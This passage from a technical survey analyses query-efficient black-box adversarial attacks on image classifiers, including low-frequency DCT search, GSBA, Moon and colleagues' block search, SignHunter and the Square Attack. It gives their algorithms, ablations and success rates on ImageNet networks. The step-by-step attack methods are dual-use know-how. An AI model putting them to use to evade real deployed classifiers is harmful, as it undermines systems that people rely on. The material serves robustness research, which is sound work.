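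On ImageNet, the networks were most sensitive to middle frequencies, less sensitive to low ones, and relatively robust to high ones. Adding the same wave to every image, with each pixel value changed by at most 20/255, changed 62–76% of the predictions of all four architectures tested. Random noise with the same ℓ∞ bound changed 15–20%. Multilayer perceptrons, which have no convolutions, mostly lacked such sensitive frequencies, which suggests that the sensitivity comes from the architecture and not just the photographs.

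Random noise is a better control than single pixels. Changing one pixel by the full range almost never fooled the networks, but that change has a Euclidean length of at most √3, or about 1.7, while the wave's length is about 21 on a 224×224 colour image. A perturbation twelve times as long has a large advantage whatever its pattern.

Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, added single waves of fixed Euclidean length to images and found that ordinarily trained networks were highly sensitive to all frequencies except the lowest. This finding is compatible with the low-frequency prior, because their sensitivity map for ImageNet covers only waves of up to 31 cycles along each axis, while a 224-pixel image can hold 112. A DCT search with r = 1/8 includes waves of up to 13.5 cycles, and one with r = 1/2 includes waves of up to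 55.5. The frequencies at the high end of this map are therefore in the lower part of the full spectrum. The few very slow waves to which the networks are robust make up a small part of the DCT search space, so including them wastes few queries.

Yin and colleagues also computed adversarial perturbations on CIFAR-10 with full access to the weights. For the normally trained network, these perturbations were spread evenly over all frequencies. If the gradient has the same spread, a low-frequency space contains only its proportional share of the gradient, and searching there saves no queries. This is consistent with SimBA gaining nothing from cosine waves on CIFAR-10. Yin and colleagues add that a network sensitive to almost all frequencies should also have plenty of adversarial examples at low ones. A low-frequency attack can therefore succeed even when it saves no queries.

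*Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models* (Krishnamachari, 2023) measures a model's sensitivity to each frequency by taking the Fourier transform of its gradient. This works because the transform preserves lengths and angles, so the result is the same gradient in frequency coordinates. The sensitive frequencies vary with the dataset, training method and architecture, so no single r can be best for every classifier. An attacker without the weights cannot measure these sensitivities beforehand.

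### Cosine waves against a smooth grid

Low-frequency and coarse-grid searches rely on nearly the same property of the gradient. *QEBA* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2020) compared them in a boundary-based attack that uses only the predicted class. Both methods reduced the image to 9,408 dimensions. One drew noise on a 56 × 56 grid and enlarged it with bilinear interpolation, and the other kept the lowest quarter of the DCT frequencies along each axis. Interpolation leaves no sharp edges between grid cells, so this comparison does not test tiles. The table gives the share of targeted attacks on ResNet-18 that reached a mean squared error of 0.001.

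| Queries | All pixels | Bilinear grid | Low DCT frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 16% | 40% | 42% |
| 10,000 | 50% | 74% | 76% |
| 20,000 | 84% | 98% | 96% |

Li and colleagues used 50 pairs of images, so a difference of two percentage points corresponds to a single attack. Both spaces clearly beat the search over all pixels, but the results don't show which of the two is better. A third space, built from the gradients of five surrogate models, did no better, even though it required access to those models.

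Li and colleagues also report that a subspace with a sixteenth of the dimensions captured half of the gradient's length, or a quarter of its squared length. Squared alignment therefore increases by a factor of 0.25 × 16 = 4, so alignment doubles. They state that with 100 queries it rises from about 0.02 to about 0.06, but by their own theorem it would be about 0.04 for a subspace of this size and could be at most 0.052.

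This measurement also shows that inferring the energy share from successful attacks is misleading. The Carlini-Wagner attack at r = 1/8 needed perturbations 1.6 times as long as without the restriction. If the loss were linear, this would imply an energy share of 1/1.6², or about 40%, in a space with only a quarter as many dimensions. Part of the difference may come from the networks, but an attack that uses the weights also takes many steps on a curved loss surface and can find small perturbations that the gradient at one image does not predict.

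### Low frequencies in a current attack

*GSBA^K* (Reza, Jin and colleagues, 2025) still uses the low-frequency prior, sampling from the DCT space with r = 1/4. The attack is score-based and requires no surrogate. K is the number of top predictions the attacker wants to change, and K = 1 is the ordinary task of changing the predicted class.

The attack begins by estimating the gradient at the original image from 30 low-frequency noise samples and moving along the estimate, repeating this until the classifier errs. It then searches back along the straight line to the original image for a point on the decision boundary, where the correct class and a wrong one have equal scores. In each later round, the attacker estimates the gradient at the current boundary point. For an untargeted attack, the estimate is

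ĝ = Σᵢ F(x + zᵢ)·zᵢ

where the zᵢ are low-frequency noise samples and F is the margin by which the wrong class leads. F is zero on the boundary, so there is no need to subtract a reference value. The estimate and the direction from the original image to the boundary point define a plane. The attacker searches along a semicircle in this plane for a boundary point closer to the original. The number of noise samples grows with the square root of the round number, since later improvements require a more accurate gradient.

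Reza and colleagues used ResNet-50 to compare the attack with the Square Attack, the random search by Andriushchenko and colleagues. The table gives success rates within 10,000 queries for K = 1.

| Goal | ℓ2 bound | Square Attack | GSBA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted | 1 | 58.1% | 76.8% |
| Untargeted | 2 | 85.6% | 94.6% |
| Untargeted | 4 | 98.8% | 99.6% |
| Targeted | 2 | 8.1% | 23.4% |
| Targeted | 4 | 35.5% | 71.6% |
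| Targeted | 6 | 60.1% | 90.5% |

The advantage is largest for targeted attacks and tight bounds. In untargeted attacks with only 1,000 queries, the two methods were almost equal at bounds of 2 and 4. Gradient estimation with a low-frequency prior can therefore beat random search under an ℓ2 bound when the attacker has enough queries and must find a small perturbation. Because the Square Attack uses neither low frequencies nor a search along the boundary, we can't tell from this comparison how much each contributes.

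Reza and colleagues also used SimBA-DCT as a baseline, but halved its step length to 0.1 because its perturbations were often too long for the tighter bounds. By the formula √T·ε, a bound of 2 leaves room for 100 accepted waves with steps of 0.2 and 400 with steps of 0.1.

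## Searching corners from coarse blocks to fine ones

Under an ℓ∞ bound, an attacker can ignore the size of the gradient values and look only for their signs. Successful ℓ∞ perturbations usually lie at a corner, where every pixel value has changed by exactly +ε or −ε. An attacker can therefore try corners directly and compare the losses, as two attacks from 2019 do. Both start with large groups of pixel values and move on to smaller ones.

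### Why corners are enough

To first order, a perturbation δ changes the loss by a sum with one term per pixel value:

L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + Σᵢ gᵢ·δᵢ,  with −ε ≤ δᵢ ≤ ε

The limit on each δᵢ doesn't depend on the others, so the attacker can maximise each term separately. The best δᵢ is +ε where gᵢ is positive and −ε where it is negative. The best perturbation is therefore a corner, and it raises the loss by ε·Σ|gᵢ|. An attacker who has the weights and takes this single step is using the fast gradient sign method (FGSM).

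Moon, An and Song (2019), in *Parsimonious Black-Box Adversarial Attacks via Efficient Combinatorial Optimization*, checked whether stronger attacks also end at corners. They ran projected gradient ascent with the true gradient until it converged, on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, and found that it had changed most pixel values by +ε or −ε. ImageNet gave similar results. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because sign steps push any value whose gradient keeps its sign to the limit, whether or not the limit is the best place for it.

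An attack can succeed without finding the best corner. In *There are No Bit Parts for Sign Bits in Black-Box Attacks*, Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly (2019) repeated the one-step test from *Prior Convictions*, this time with correct signs for the 30% of coordinates with the largest gradient values. Networks for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet misclassified about 70% of the resulting images.

The argument for corners depends on the loss being close to linear. If the loss curves upwards in each pixel value, some corner is still optimal, but if it curves downwards, the best change to a pixel can lie between −ε and +ε. Pixels near black or white are a smaller problem, because the attacker still chooses between two extreme values. With ε = 0.05, for example, a pixel at 0.02 can be moved to 0 or 0.07.

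An ℓ2 bound is a bigger obstacle to corner search because the best first-order perturbation is then proportional to the gradient, so the gradient's magnitudes matter as well as its signs. An attacker who changes every pixel value by the same magnitude can change each by at most ε/√d, where d is the number of pixel values. On Inception v3 with ε = 5, that limit is 0.0097, about a fifth of the usual ℓ∞ bound.

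### Choosing a set of blocks

An image with d pixel values has 2^d corners, far too many to try. Moon and colleagues describe a corner by the set S of positions at +ε, with all other positions at −ε, and write F(S) for the resulting loss. The attack's goal is to find the set with the highest F. To make the search manageable, they build S from square blocks, with a separate block for each colour channel.

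On ImageNet they divide a 256 × 256 grid into blocks of 32 × 32 pixels and stretch the result to the 299 × 299 pixels that Inception v3 reads. This gives 8 × 8 × 3 = 192 blocks. All of them start at −ε, and the search proceeds as follows:

1. For each block outside S, query the image with that block switched to +ε, and store the gain in the loss.
2. Take the block with the largest stored gain and measure its gain again, since S may have changed. If the new value is positive and still exceeds every other stored gain, add the block to S. If another stored gain is larger, put the block back in the list with its new value.
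3. Stop adding when the best remaining gain is zero or negative. Then go through the blocks in S in the same way, switching back to −ε those whose removal raises the loss.
4. Split every block into four, let each quarter inherit its parent's sign, and repeat.

Step 2 is known as lazy greedy search. Suppose blocks A, B and C have stored gains of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. After adding A, the attacker measures B again and gets 0.3. This is still above C's stored 0.1, so the attacker adds B without using a query on C, whereas an ordinary greedy search would have measured both.

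Moon and colleagues work through the 192 blocks in batches of 64, because measuring them all before changing any would delay the attack. They also make only one round of additions and removals at each block size. The attack has one setting, the initial block size, and no step size or learning rate.

### Submodularity and the guarantee

The shortcut in step 2 is safe if a block's gain can only shrink as S grows. A function with this property is submodular: for any set A contained in a larger set B, and any element e outside B,

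F(A ∪ {e}) − F(A) ≥ F(B ∪ {e}) − F(B)

With a linear loss the two sides are equal, because each block contributes the same amount whatever the others do, so one pass over the blocks would find the best set. Real classifiers are not linear, and Moon and colleagues show that even a linear classifier can break the condition once its score passes through the standard classification loss. Their example has two pixels, ε = 1 and the loss log(1 + e^(δ₁+δ₂)). The loss is 0.13 with both pixels at −1, 0.69 with one at +1, and 2.13 with both at +1. Switching the second pixel to +1 therefore gains 0.57 if the first is at −1 and 1.43 if the first is at +1, so the gain grows instead of shrinking.

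In this example the violation does no harm, because both gains are positive and the greedy search still reaches the best corner. In general, though, a stored gain may be too low, and the search may pass over a block that has become valuable.

For a submodular function that is never negative, there is a known guarantee. If no single addition or removal improves S, then either S or its complement reaches at least a third of the maximum. Moon and colleagues extend this to functions that are only approximately submodular:

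2F(S) + F(V∖S) ≥ F(C) + ξ·λ

Here V is the set of all blocks and C is the best possible set. λ compares the separate gains of two blocks with their joint gain, taking the worst case over all pairs and starting sets. It is negative when the joint gain is larger. ξ is a count that grows roughly with the square of the number of blocks. With 192 blocks, and S and C each containing a random half of them, ξ is about 9,200. If the highest possible loss were 10, a single pair of blocks whose joint gain exceeded the sum of their separate gains by 0.0011 would be enough to make the guarantee empty. In the two-pixel example, the excess is 0.87.

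The guarantee is even weaker for targeted attacks, which maximise the negative of a loss. The attacker must add a constant to keep F above zero, and this constant makes up most of the total, so a guarantee of reaching a third of that total means little. Even in the ideal case, a third of the highest loss may not be enough to change the predicted class.

Moon and colleagues do not measure λ on a real network. Their practical evidence comes from 100 CIFAR-10 images. On these, greedy additions alone reached about the same loss as the attack with true gradients, and local search with removals reached a slightly higher loss. Greedy search thus works well on classifiers, but the theorem doesn't explain why.

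### What the block search saved

Moon and colleagues compared their attack with NES and with the bandit attack that uses memory and tiles, testing them against Inception v3 on 10,000 ImageNet images. They allowed 10,000 queries per image and retuned the two older attacks for the smaller bounds.

| ε | Failure rate, bandit | Failure rate, blocks | Mean queries, bandit | Mean queries, blocks | On images NES solved, bandit | On images NES solved, blocks |
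|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 5.1% | 1.5% | 1,030 | 722 | 603 | 376 |
| 0.03 | 8.7% | 4.1% | 1,382 | 1,129 | 774 | 537 |
| 0.01 | 27.6% | 18.7% | 2,318 | 2,141 | 1,052 | 852 |

At ε = 0.05, the block search needed 38% fewer queries than the bandit on the images that NES solved, and it failed less than a third as often. Moon and colleagues point out that the gap in success rates widens as the bound tightens, from 3.6 to 8.9 percentage points. The relative advantage shrinks, however. At ε = 0.01, the block search needed only 19% fewer queries and failed two-thirds as often as the bandit. A tighter bound probably requires more of the signs to be right, and coarse blocks can't provide them.

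In targeted attacks with up to 100,000 queries, the block search took a mean of 7,485 queries and failed on 0.1% of 1,000 images, while NES took 16,284 and failed on 0.3%. On the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, with a limit of 20,000 queries, the block search succeeded on 48.0% of images and the bandit attack on 38.6%. Projected gradient ascent with the true gradient succeeded on 47.2% in a single run of 20 steps. Restricting the search to corners seems to have lowered the success rate little or not at all, at least on this network.

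The query counts also show how coarse the successful perturbations were. Each block needs at least one query per round, so successive rounds take at least 192, 768, 3,072 and 12,288 queries. An attack limited to 10,000 queries can finish the round with 8-pixel blocks but not the one with 4-pixel blocks. At ε = 0.05 the median successful attack took 237 queries, so about half of the successes came during the first round, when blocks are about 37 pixels wide on the full image, or very soon after it.

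Moon and colleagues tested initial block sizes of 32, 64 and 128 pixels and found that the success rate stayed high and varied little. This makes sense because the coarser rounds need few queries. Starting at 128 pixels instead of 32 adds a round of 12 blocks and a round of 48 before the round of 192, which can take as few as 60 extra queries. The bandit's results varied more, but Moon and colleagues changed three of its settings at once, two of them over a hundredfold range. They tested no initial size below 32 pixels for their own attack, so the results do not show how much worse it would perform without coarse blocks.

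### SignHunter: the whole vector, then halves, then quarters

SignHunter, the attack by Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly, is simpler. It writes the signs as one long vector s and queries the image x + εs. It then flips all the signs and keeps the change unless the loss falls. It does the same with the first half, the second half, each quarter, each eighth, and so on down to single coordinates. It keeps no list of gains and tries each group only once.

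For a linear loss, flipping a group G changes the loss by

−2ε · Σ sᵢ·gᵢ  (summed over the coordinates i in G)

so each query works as a vote. Coordinates whose sign is already right vote against the flip, the others vote for it, and each has a weight equal to the size of its gradient value.

This example uses eight coordinates with the gradient (3, 1, 2, −1, −2, −4, 1, −3), and every sign starts positive. The score in the table is Σ sᵢgᵢ, which starts at −3 and could reach 17. Multiplying it by ε gives the change in the loss relative to the original image.

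| Coordinates flipped | Signs tried | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–8 | − − − − − − − − | 3 | keep |
| 1–4 | + + + + − − − − | 13 | keep |
| 5–8 | + + + + + + + + | −3 | undo |
| 1–2 | − − + + − − − − | 5 | undo |
| 3–4 | + + − − − − − − | 11 | undo |
| 5–6 | + + + + + + − − | 1 | undo |
| 7–8 | + + + + − − + + | 9 | undo |
| 4 | + + + − − − − − | 15 | keep |
| 7 | + + + − − − + − | 17 | keep |

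The table leaves out the six other single flips, all of which lower the score. Including the query for the starting vector, the full search takes 16 queries. Flipping the coordinates one at a time would take only nine, but after three queries its score would still be −3, while SignHunter's is already 13.

For n coordinates, the search makes 2^(⌈log₂ n⌉ + 1) − 1 flips, which is between 2n − 1 and about 4n. If the loss is linear, the final round alone finds every correct sign, so after that many flips SignHunter is at least as effective as FGSM. The earlier rounds are there to raise the loss quickly. For Inception v3 the formula gives 1,048,575 flips, some of them on empty groups because n is not a power of two. An attack limited to 10,000 queries can make less than 1% of these flips.

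Even a cleverer method that counted wrong signs could not recover all the signs in so few queries. Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly cite a lower bound of n/log₂(n + 1) queries, about 14,900 on Inception v3, for an attacker who learns from each query exactly how many signs are wrong. Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly also tried to estimate the number of wrong signs from the loss, but existing search methods failed when the gradient values differed in size.

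The 2019 pseudocode differs slightly from the method described in the text, which compares the first flip with the starting vector. The pseudocode sets the best loss to minus infinity and never queries the starting vector, so it always keeps the first flip.

### How SignHunter performed

The next table shows the results on Inception v3 for 1,000 ImageNet images and at most 10,000 queries.

| | Failure rate, ℓ∞ | Mean queries, ℓ∞ | Failure rate, ℓ2 | Mean queries, ℓ2 |
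|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 26% | 1,536 | 42% | 1,394 |
| Bandit with memory and tiles | 7% | 1,010 | 11% | 1,636 |
| SignHunter | 2% | 579 | 23% | 1,986 |

Under the ℓ∞ bound, SignHunter used 43% fewer queries than the bandit and failed less often. Part of the saving comes from querying at the full distance ε, so that every query tests a potential adversarial example, whereas NES and the bandit use their queries to estimate the gradient.

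Under the ℓ2 bound, SignHunter failed about twice as often as the bandit. Andriushchenko and colleagues found a larger gap on an MNIST network trained to resist ℓ∞ attacks. With an ℓ2 bound of 2.5, the network's accuracy was 94.9% under SignHunter and 32.4% under the bandit. A perturbation of length 2.5 spread equally over 784 pixels changes each pixel by only 0.09, whereas this kind of training typically prepares an MNIST network for changes of 0.3 in every pixel.

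The published version, *Sign Bits Are All You Need for Black-Box Attacks* (Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly, 2020), reports that SignHunter fails 3.8 times less often than the best combination of earlier attacks. This figure combines three datasets and both bounds, and more than half of the earlier attacks' failures come from MNIST. On ImageNet, the best earlier attacks failed on 7% and 11% of images under the two bounds, a lower total than SignHunter's 2% and 23%. The baselines may also have been poorly tuned. The bandit attack was tuned on an artificial loss function instead of a classifier, and it failed on 95% of CIFAR-10 images under the ℓ∞ bound against a network with no defence.

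### A spatial prior in the order of the pixels

Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly describe SignHunter as needing no prior about the data. But its groups are ranges of consecutive coordinates, so their shape depends on how the attacker turns the image into a vector, which the 2019 paper does not specify. The usual layouts run row by row, either keeping each pixel's three colours together, as is standard in TensorFlow, or storing one whole colour channel after another, as in PyTorch. In both, consecutive coordinates mostly belong to neighbouring pixels.

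With each pixel's colour values kept together, a row of a 299-pixel image has 897 values. The first split divides the image into top and bottom halves, and later splits produce thinner horizontal bands. When there are 256 groups, each has 1,048 values, slightly more than a row. The next groups are 175 pixels wide and one pixel high, whereas a square with the same area would measure about 13 × 13 pixels. Successful attacks take 579 queries on average, and an attack of that length has only just started on these smaller groups when it ends.

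The order of the coordinates matters a great deal when the groups are this large. Rearranging the eight-coordinate gradient so that positive and negative values alternate, as in (3, −2, 1, −3, 2, −1, 1, −4), makes the values within each half nearly cancel. The score is then 3 instead of 13 after three queries, and 7 after eight, when the attacker has tried all the quarters. Flipping single coordinates still brings it to 17.

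On a real image, shuffling the coordinates would make the gradient values cancel as they do in random grouping. If the values are Gaussian, K random groups achieve a fraction √(K/d) of FGSM's first-order gain, or about 3% for 256 groups on Inception v3. In the test by Ilyas and colleagues, a step with 20% of that gain fooled the classifier on just over 60% of images, so a step with 3% would be unlikely to produce SignHunter's 98% success rate. The linear approximation is rough at this distance, but the contiguous groups probably account for much of SignHunter's success. A run with shuffled coordinates would test this.

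Results from very short attacks support the same interpretation. On an ImageNet network trained against transferred attacks, with ε = 0.0625, SignHunter raised the error rate from 26.7% to 40.6% within 20 queries. By then it had tried no group smaller than a sixteenth of the vector.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Structure Estimation under Label-Only Oracles via Spectral Sensitivity*, examine the same way of splitting the vector in RayS and ADBA, two attacks that use only the predicted class. They note that consecutive ranges exploit the correlation between neighbouring gradient values, but that equal ranges often cut through coherent regions. A range can then contain gradient values with opposite signs, whose effects cancel. Their attack starts from a pattern based on the image's frequency content and keeps its regions together during the search.

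Attacks that don't estimate gradients therefore still use the spatial prior. Moon and colleagues use it explicitly, with square blocks, and SignHunter gets a cruder version from the pixel order. Both attacks fix the group boundaries before the first query. If a sensitive region crosses a boundary, the attacker can match its outline only by splitting the groups further, and each round of splitting doubles the number of queries in SignHunter and quadruples it in the block search.

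## Why random search caught up

The block search and SignHunter use fixed groups of pixels, whereas the Square Attack changes the colour of a square at a random place in the image. It keeps the change if the loss rises and undoes it otherwise. This is random search, a method that Andriushchenko and colleagues trace to a 1963 paper by Rastrigin. The attacker remembers only the current image and its loss, but under the ℓ∞ bound the bandit with memory and tiles needed 5 to 13 times as many queries as the Square Attack.

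### One square per query

Under an ℓ∞ bound, the attack has six steps:

1. Give every column of pixels a random offset of +ε or −ε in each colour channel. This covers the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide. Query the striped image.
2. Read the side length h of the next square from a fixed schedule.
3. Place an h × h square at random anywhere in the image.
4. Draw one random sign per colour channel, and set the perturbation of every pixel in the square to +ε or −ε accordingly.
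5. Clip the pixel values to the range from 0 to 1 and query the result once.
6. If the loss has risen, keep the new image. Otherwise go back to the previous one. Repeat from step 2 until the classifier errs or the queries run out.

Every image the attacker queries is therefore a corner, except at pixels near black or white. The published pseudocode adds 2ε or −2ε inside the square and then projects the result back to the bound, which has the same effect as overwriting the old signs.

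The schedule sets the share p of the image that a square covers. For an image w pixels wide, the square's side h is √(p·w²), rounded to the nearest whole number. The share starts at 0.05 and, with a limit of 10,000 queries, halves after 10, 50, 200, 1,000, 2,000, 4,000, 6,000 and 8,000 steps. On a 224-pixel image, the squares are 50 pixels wide at first, 35 after 10 steps, 25 after 50, 18 after 200 and 3 at the end. The starting value of p is the attack's only setting, and it needs little tuning. On ResNet-50, the mean number of queries stayed below 140 for every starting value that Andriushchenko and colleagues tried between 0.0125 and 0.4.

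A square 50 pixels wide fits into a 224 × 224 image at 175 × 175 = 30,625 positions, and each position allows eight combinations of signs. The block search begins with only 192 blocks on a fixed grid. Squares can also overlap, so the attacker can build irregular shapes out of large squares before moving to smaller ones.

A linear loss shows why the squares have to shrink during the attack. A square that covers 5% of the image erases on average 5% of what the attack has gained so far, because it replaces selected signs with random ones. At the start the attack has gained little, so a large square erases little and can change the loss a lot. As the gains grow, so does the average damage, until large squares rarely improve the result.

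Wang (2022), in *Evaluation of Four Black-box Adversarial Attacks and Some Query-efficient Improvement Analysis*, tested other schedules for shrinking the squares. One that shrank them sooner raised the mean number of queries on Inception v3 from 218 to 272, while a milder variation changed the mean by less than 10% on all three networks. Wang's version of the original schedule includes an extra halving after 500 steps.

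Wang also tried changing several squares per query. On ResNet-50, the mean number of queries rose from 78 with one square to 84 with two, 102 with four and 194 with sixteen. Changing sixteen squares erases more of the earlier gain than changing one, and the attacker may have to discard a good square because of bad ones in the same query.

### The ℓ2 version

At each step, the ℓ2 version picks two square windows of the perturbation at random and sets the second to zero. In each channel, the first window gains the squared length that the second lost. Its new content is a mixture of its old content and a fixed pattern with two peaks of opposite sign that fade towards the edges. The step also uses up any length that clipping has freed, so the whole perturbation always has length ε before the next clipping.

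The attack starts from a 5 × 5 grid of such patterns, with p = 0.1. On ResNet-50 it took 616 queries on average and failed on 0.7% of images. Drawing an independent sign for every value in the pattern raised the average to 1,050 queries and the failure rate to 3.3%. The other choices mattered less. Using a pattern with one peak took 650 queries, and starting from stripes or random noise took between 655 and 696.

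### The comparison on three networks

Andriushchenko and colleagues attacked 1,000 ImageNet images with ε = 0.05 and a limit of 10,000 queries. Each table cell gives the results for Inception v3, ResNet-50 and VGG-16-BN, in that order, except that the block search has results for Inception v3 only.

| Attack | Mean queries | Median queries | Failure rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bandit with memory and tiles | 957 / 727 / 394 | 218 / 136 / 36 | 3.4 / 1.4 / 2.0 |
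| Block search | 722 | 237 | 1.5 |
| CMA-ES on tiles | 630 / 270 / 219 | 259 / 143 / 107 | 0.8 / 0.0 / 0.1 |
| Diagonal CMA on tiles, corners only | 424 / 417 / 211 | 20 / 20 / 2 | 2.3 / 1.2 / 0.5 |
| SignHunter | 471 / 129 / 95 | 95 / 39 / 43 | 1.0 / 0.1 / 0.3 |
| Square Attack | 197 / 73 / 31 | 24 / 11 / 1 | 0.3 / 0.0 / 0.0 |

The Square Attack had the lowest mean number of queries on every network, and its failure rate was never higher than a competitor's. SignHunter came closest, averaging 1.8 to 3.1 times as many queries. Only the corner version of diagonal CMA, an evolution strategy from Meunier and colleagues, had a lower median on any network, with 20 queries to the Square Attack's 24 on Inception v3. The results for the block search and the two evolution strategies come from their original papers, which used different samples of images. Andriushchenko and colleagues ran the other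 attacks themselves.

These results vary little with the random seed. Across ten runs on ResNet-50 with different seeds, the Square Attack's mean query count was 72, with a standard deviation of 2. Wang's rerun gave means of 217, 78 and 31. Krone, Hoemann and Hallerbach (2026) measured 221 on Inception v3 in *Reinforcement Learning Inspired Black-box Adversarial Attacks for Computer Vision*.

The bandit does better here than in *Prior Convictions* because Andriushchenko and colleagues fixed a bug in its code. The networks are designed for standardised images, whose pixel values have been shifted and scaled in a fixed way, but the code skipped this step when it selected the correctly classified images. The bandit therefore attacked images that the network classified correctly even without standardisation, and these are probably harder to attack than average.

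The correction improved most of the published results. Under ℓ∞, the failure rate on VGG fell from 8.4% to 2.0%, and the mean number of queries on Inception v3 fell from 1,117 to 957. Under ℓ2, the failure rates fell from 15.5% to 9.8%, from 9.7% to 6.8%, and, on VGG, from 17.2% to 10.2%. The uncorrected VGG rate had made the bandit look worse than NES, which failed on 11.6% of the images. The bandit is slightly ahead after the correction, but Andriushchenko and colleagues did not rerun NES, whose published rate may have the same fault.

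Wang reports higher failure rates for the bandit, at 8.4% on Inception v3, 3.4% on ResNet-50 and 4.6% on VGG-16-BN. Ilyas and colleagues published the Inception and VGG rates the other way around in 2018, with 4.6% for Inception v3 and 8.4% for VGG-16-BN. A copying error is more likely than coincidence, so Wang's rates are weak evidence against the corrected ones.

### What full-size steps contribute

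The Square Attack differs from the bandit in many ways, so Andriushchenko and colleagues changed one part of the attack at a time on ResNet-50 to separate their effects. In the "scattered" variant, the attacker changes as many pixels as the square would contain, but picks them at random from the whole image. Every variant succeeded on every image.

| Pixels changed | Random signs | Start | Mean queries | Median queries |
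|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered | one per value | random | 393 | 132 |
| Scattered | one per value | vertical stripes | 401 | 48 |
| Scattered | one per channel | vertical stripes | 339 | 53 |
| Square | one per value | vertical stripes | 153 | 15 |
| Square | one for all channels | vertical stripes | 129 | 18 |
| Rectangle | one per channel | vertical stripes | 93 | 16 |
| Square | one per channel | random | 91 | 26 |
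| Square | one per channel | random squares | 90 | 20 |
| Square | one per channel | horizontal stripes | 83 | 18 |
| Square | one per channel | vertical stripes | 73 | 11 |

The random search in the first row uses no assumptions about neighbouring pixels. Its median of 132 queries is close to the bandit's 136, and its mean of 393 is little more than half of the bandit's 727, even though the bandit uses both memory and tiles. NES, which estimates gradients, is the fairer comparison because it has no prior either. In Wang's test on the same architecture, NES averaged 1,335 queries, more than three times as many as random search, and failed on 8.7% of the images.

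This gain must come from how the attacker uses the queries, not from better information about the gradient. On a linear loss, the expected squared alignment has the same limit of about k/d for random search and NES.

As in SignHunter, every query in random search tests a candidate at the full distance and can end the attack. NES and the bandit move each pixel by only 0.01 per step, so they need at least five steps to reach a bound of 0.05. Random search also discards bad candidates, so they don't move the image in the wrong direction as a bad gradient estimate does. It compares the actual losses at two corners, so a slope that holds only over a tiny distance can't mislead it.

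Meunier and colleagues tested corners more directly by running diagonal CMA both with continuous tile values and with tiles restricted to +ε or −ε. *Consensus-based optimization for closed-box adversarial attacks and a connection to evolution strategies* (Roith, Bungert and Wacker, 2025) reprints the continuous results. Restricting tiles to corners reduced the median number of queries from 189 to 20 on Inception v3, from 95 to 20 on ResNet-50 and from 55 to 2 on VGG-16-BN. The mean fell only on Inception v3, from 533 to 424, and rose on the other two networks. Corners make attacks on easy images succeed very quickly, but they can hinder this particular optimiser on hard ones.

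Moves between corners at the full budget therefore best explain the first part of the gain, from the bandit's 727 queries to about 400. The ablation does not separate their effect from that of keeping or discarding each change, because every variant does both.

### What the squares contribute

Most of the gain comes from the shape of the changes. With a striped start, replacing scattered pixels with squares reduced the mean from 401 to 153 queries, and using one sign per channel reduced it to 73. Together, these two steps reduced the mean by a factor of 5.5, compared with 1.8 for moving from the bandit to scattered pixels.

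A shared sign helps for the same reason as a tile. Suppose that in one channel the gradient has the same value g₀ throughout an h × h block, and the attacker's square lies exactly on this block. The published update δ adds 2ε or −2ε to each value. With one shared sign, all h² terms of the inner product between δ and the gradient add up:

|⟨δ, g⟩| = 2ε·h²·|g₀|

With independent signs most of the terms cancel, and the expected size is only about

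E|⟨δ, g⟩| ≈ 2ε·0.8·h·|g₀|

For h = 50, the factors are 2,500 and 40. Both updates have the same length, but the one with a shared sign changes the loss about 60 times as much.

Real gradients are not constant over 50 pixels, so the advantage is much smaller in practice. If averaging over an h × h square retains a share ρ of the gradient's squared length inside it, using one sign for the whole square multiplies the expected squared inner product by ρ·h², the same formula as for the gain from h × h tiles. The attacker makes the same assumption as in tiling but uses it to choose the proposals, and the finished perturbation need not be constant on any grid. On scattered pixels, which are not expected to share a sign, using one sign per channel instead of one per value saved only 15% of the queries.

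Giving all three colour channels the same sign took a mean of 129 queries, compared with 73 when each channel had its own sign. A shared sign can only make a region lighter or darker, which is evidently much less effective than also being able to change its colour.

The fall from 401 to 153 queries is harder to explain, because the signs are independent in both cases. If the loss were linear, random signs on 2,500 neighbouring pixels would at first change it no more, on average, than on 2,500 scattered pixels. Andriushchenko and colleagues base their explanation on the network's first layer, which applies small filters to the image. A filter responds most when the attacker can change every pixel it covers. They prove that among all shapes with a given number of pixels, a square, or the shape closest to it, contains the largest number of complete filter windows.

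ResNet-50 begins with filters of 7 × 7 pixels. A 50 × 50 square contains 44 × 44, or 1,936, complete windows of that size and a 25 × 100 rectangle contains 1,786, while 2,500 scattered pixels almost never fill even one. The argument explains well why scattered pixels fail, but it implies only a small advantage for squares over moderately long rectangles. In the ablation, rectangles took 93 queries and squares took 73. This difference may not be due to shape alone, because the attacker drew both sides of each rectangle at random and the rectangles matched the square's area only on average.

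Roith and colleagues provide independent evidence that squares work best as proposals. Their method, consensus-based optimisation, keeps a population of candidate perturbations, pulls them towards an average weighted towards the best ones, and adds random noise. They first described each perturbation by the positions and sizes of 50 squares, whose colours they drew once and kept fixed. When NES searched over these squares on Inception v3, it failed on 29.6% of the images and took 3,267 queries on average. The consensus method took 380 queries on average but still failed on 20.9%.

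They then dropped the fixed description and added random squares to each candidate as noise. The failure rate fell to 1.2% and the mean number of queries to 227, with means of 96 on ResNet-50 and 40 on VGG-16-BN. This came close to the Square Attack but still needed 15 to 32% more queries on average, so the population and the averaging brought no advantage over a single candidate. The first version may have done badly partly because 50 squares with fixed colours cannot produce every useful perturbation.

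A similar change in the space of low DCT frequencies, under an ℓ2 bound, replaced Gaussian noise with steps along one cosine wave at a time. On ResNet-50, this raised the consensus method's success rate from 33.7% to 77.0%, although NES reached 91.8% in the same space.

### A proof that covers the slower variant

Andriushchenko and colleagues also prove that random search converges, under conditions that their best version does not meet. Let J be a smooth loss that the attacker wants to reduce, and let L be an upper limit on its curvature. The attacker accepts a proposal δ only if it lowers J, so

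J(xₜ₊₁) ≤ J(xₜ) + min{ 0, ⟨∇J(xₜ), δ⟩ + (L/2)·‖δ‖² }

If the proposals average to zero, the expected decrease in one step is at least

½·E|⟨∇J(xₜ), δ⟩| − (L/2)·E‖δ‖²

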